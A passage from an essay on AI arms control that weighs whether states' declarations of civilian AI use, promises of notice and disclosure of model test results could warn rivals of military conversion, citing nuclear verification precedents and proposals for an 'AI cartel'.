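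Declaring civilian uses of AI could falsely reassure rivals. Wohlstetter's point about plutonium supports this view, because inspectors could truthfully report that nothing was missing while the time needed to build a bomb shrank. The Geneva disarmament talks count against it, because governments there saw airliners being used peacefully and still feared they would be converted into bombers. The difference may be that the nuclear inspectors gave an official verdict of compliance, which a government can cite when it would rather not act. A declaration of AI use seems less dangerous if nobody certifies it as evidence of peaceful intentions.

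### A baseline and the cost of a lie

Declarations give others a baseline for detecting change, as supporters reply, but small changes are much harder to detect than large ones. Suppose a state reports its civilian computing load every month, and the figure normally varies with a standard deviation of 5 percent. If the state redirects 1 percent of its chips, an analyst who accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift needs about 154 months of figures. If it redirects 20 percent, one month is enough. By the earlier estimate, 1 percent of a large fleet could run several hundred attacking agents, so the baseline would miss the conversion that matters most.

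Declarations work better as a baseline when they cover facts that rarely change. If a state declares that no military unit uses the AI model its hospitals use, or that the army's only supplier is a different company, a single contract or server delivery can contradict the declaration. Such declarations are useful for intelligence analysis and drones, where fielding AI involves contracts and deliveries of this kind.

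Declarations are also said to expose a state to consequences if it later lies. For that to work, a declaration has to cover future use, for instance by promising thirty days' notice before any military unit receives the model, because a true statement about present use does not become a lie when the use changes. Such a promise does not slow a conversion, but a unit found using the model without notice would clearly breach it, so the rival could spend less time arguing about what had happened. The Krasnoyarsk radar is an encouraging case because the rule was about location and everyone could see where the radar stood. If the argument took twenty days less, the middle margin for intelligence analysis would rise from +120 to +140 days. If the army already had the model on its networks, the margin would still be −123 days.

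A promise also changes what a rival can infer. If fear of exposure meant that only 30 percent of states preparing a conversion would make the promise, the rival's estimate in the earlier example would drop from 5 percent to 1.6. This works only if states really fear exposure. Iklé expected little from world opinion, and a state that plans to win a war within a month may not care about its reputation the year after. The unwritten understanding from Shenzhen would be especially easy to break, since each government could claim to have kept its own version.

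### Adding disclosure of capability

On a stricter view, declarations of use help only when the state also discloses what its models can do. The strongest argument for this comes from the 2026 releases. If a state's software firms had moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra that September, the state would have gained the ability to solve Zero Energy but would have had nothing new to declare, because the use was the same. A rival that knew the test results could have started repairing its own networks that month, without waiting for signs of conversion.

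Sarah Kreps, in the collection on artificial general intelligence, supports openness for a related reason. She thinks the dangerous period is when states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Both could accept disclosure of test results, but if Brundage is right, competitors may not offer it.

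The results would also need context. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score depended heavily on the software around the model, and a cyber test of the public Fable 5.1 mostly measures an older model. In each case, a state could publish the lower figure without lying. The American and Chinese governments expect to exchange methods for testing models before release. This might eventually let them compare results, but agreeing on methods would not oblige either to reveal its scores. Disclosure may also alarm a rival, and Volpe's work suggests that some governments would disclose for that purpose.

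A rival needs to know more than how capable a model is. Once the model was on military networks, rivals no longer had warning of new intelligence uses, even though the model had become no more capable. A declaration would therefore have to cover which models the armed forces run, for which tasks, and how soon they receive new versions.

In a later chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest making part of this visible through an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would use watermarks, distinct hardware or special safety protocols to enforce a difference between military and civilian systems. They argue that companies would join because governments might pay more for compliant products and shut others out of profitable markets. Distinct hardware looks the most promising, since inspectors could examine it. A watermark would do little against a state that controls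 the developer, because its engineers could remove the mark along with the safeguards.
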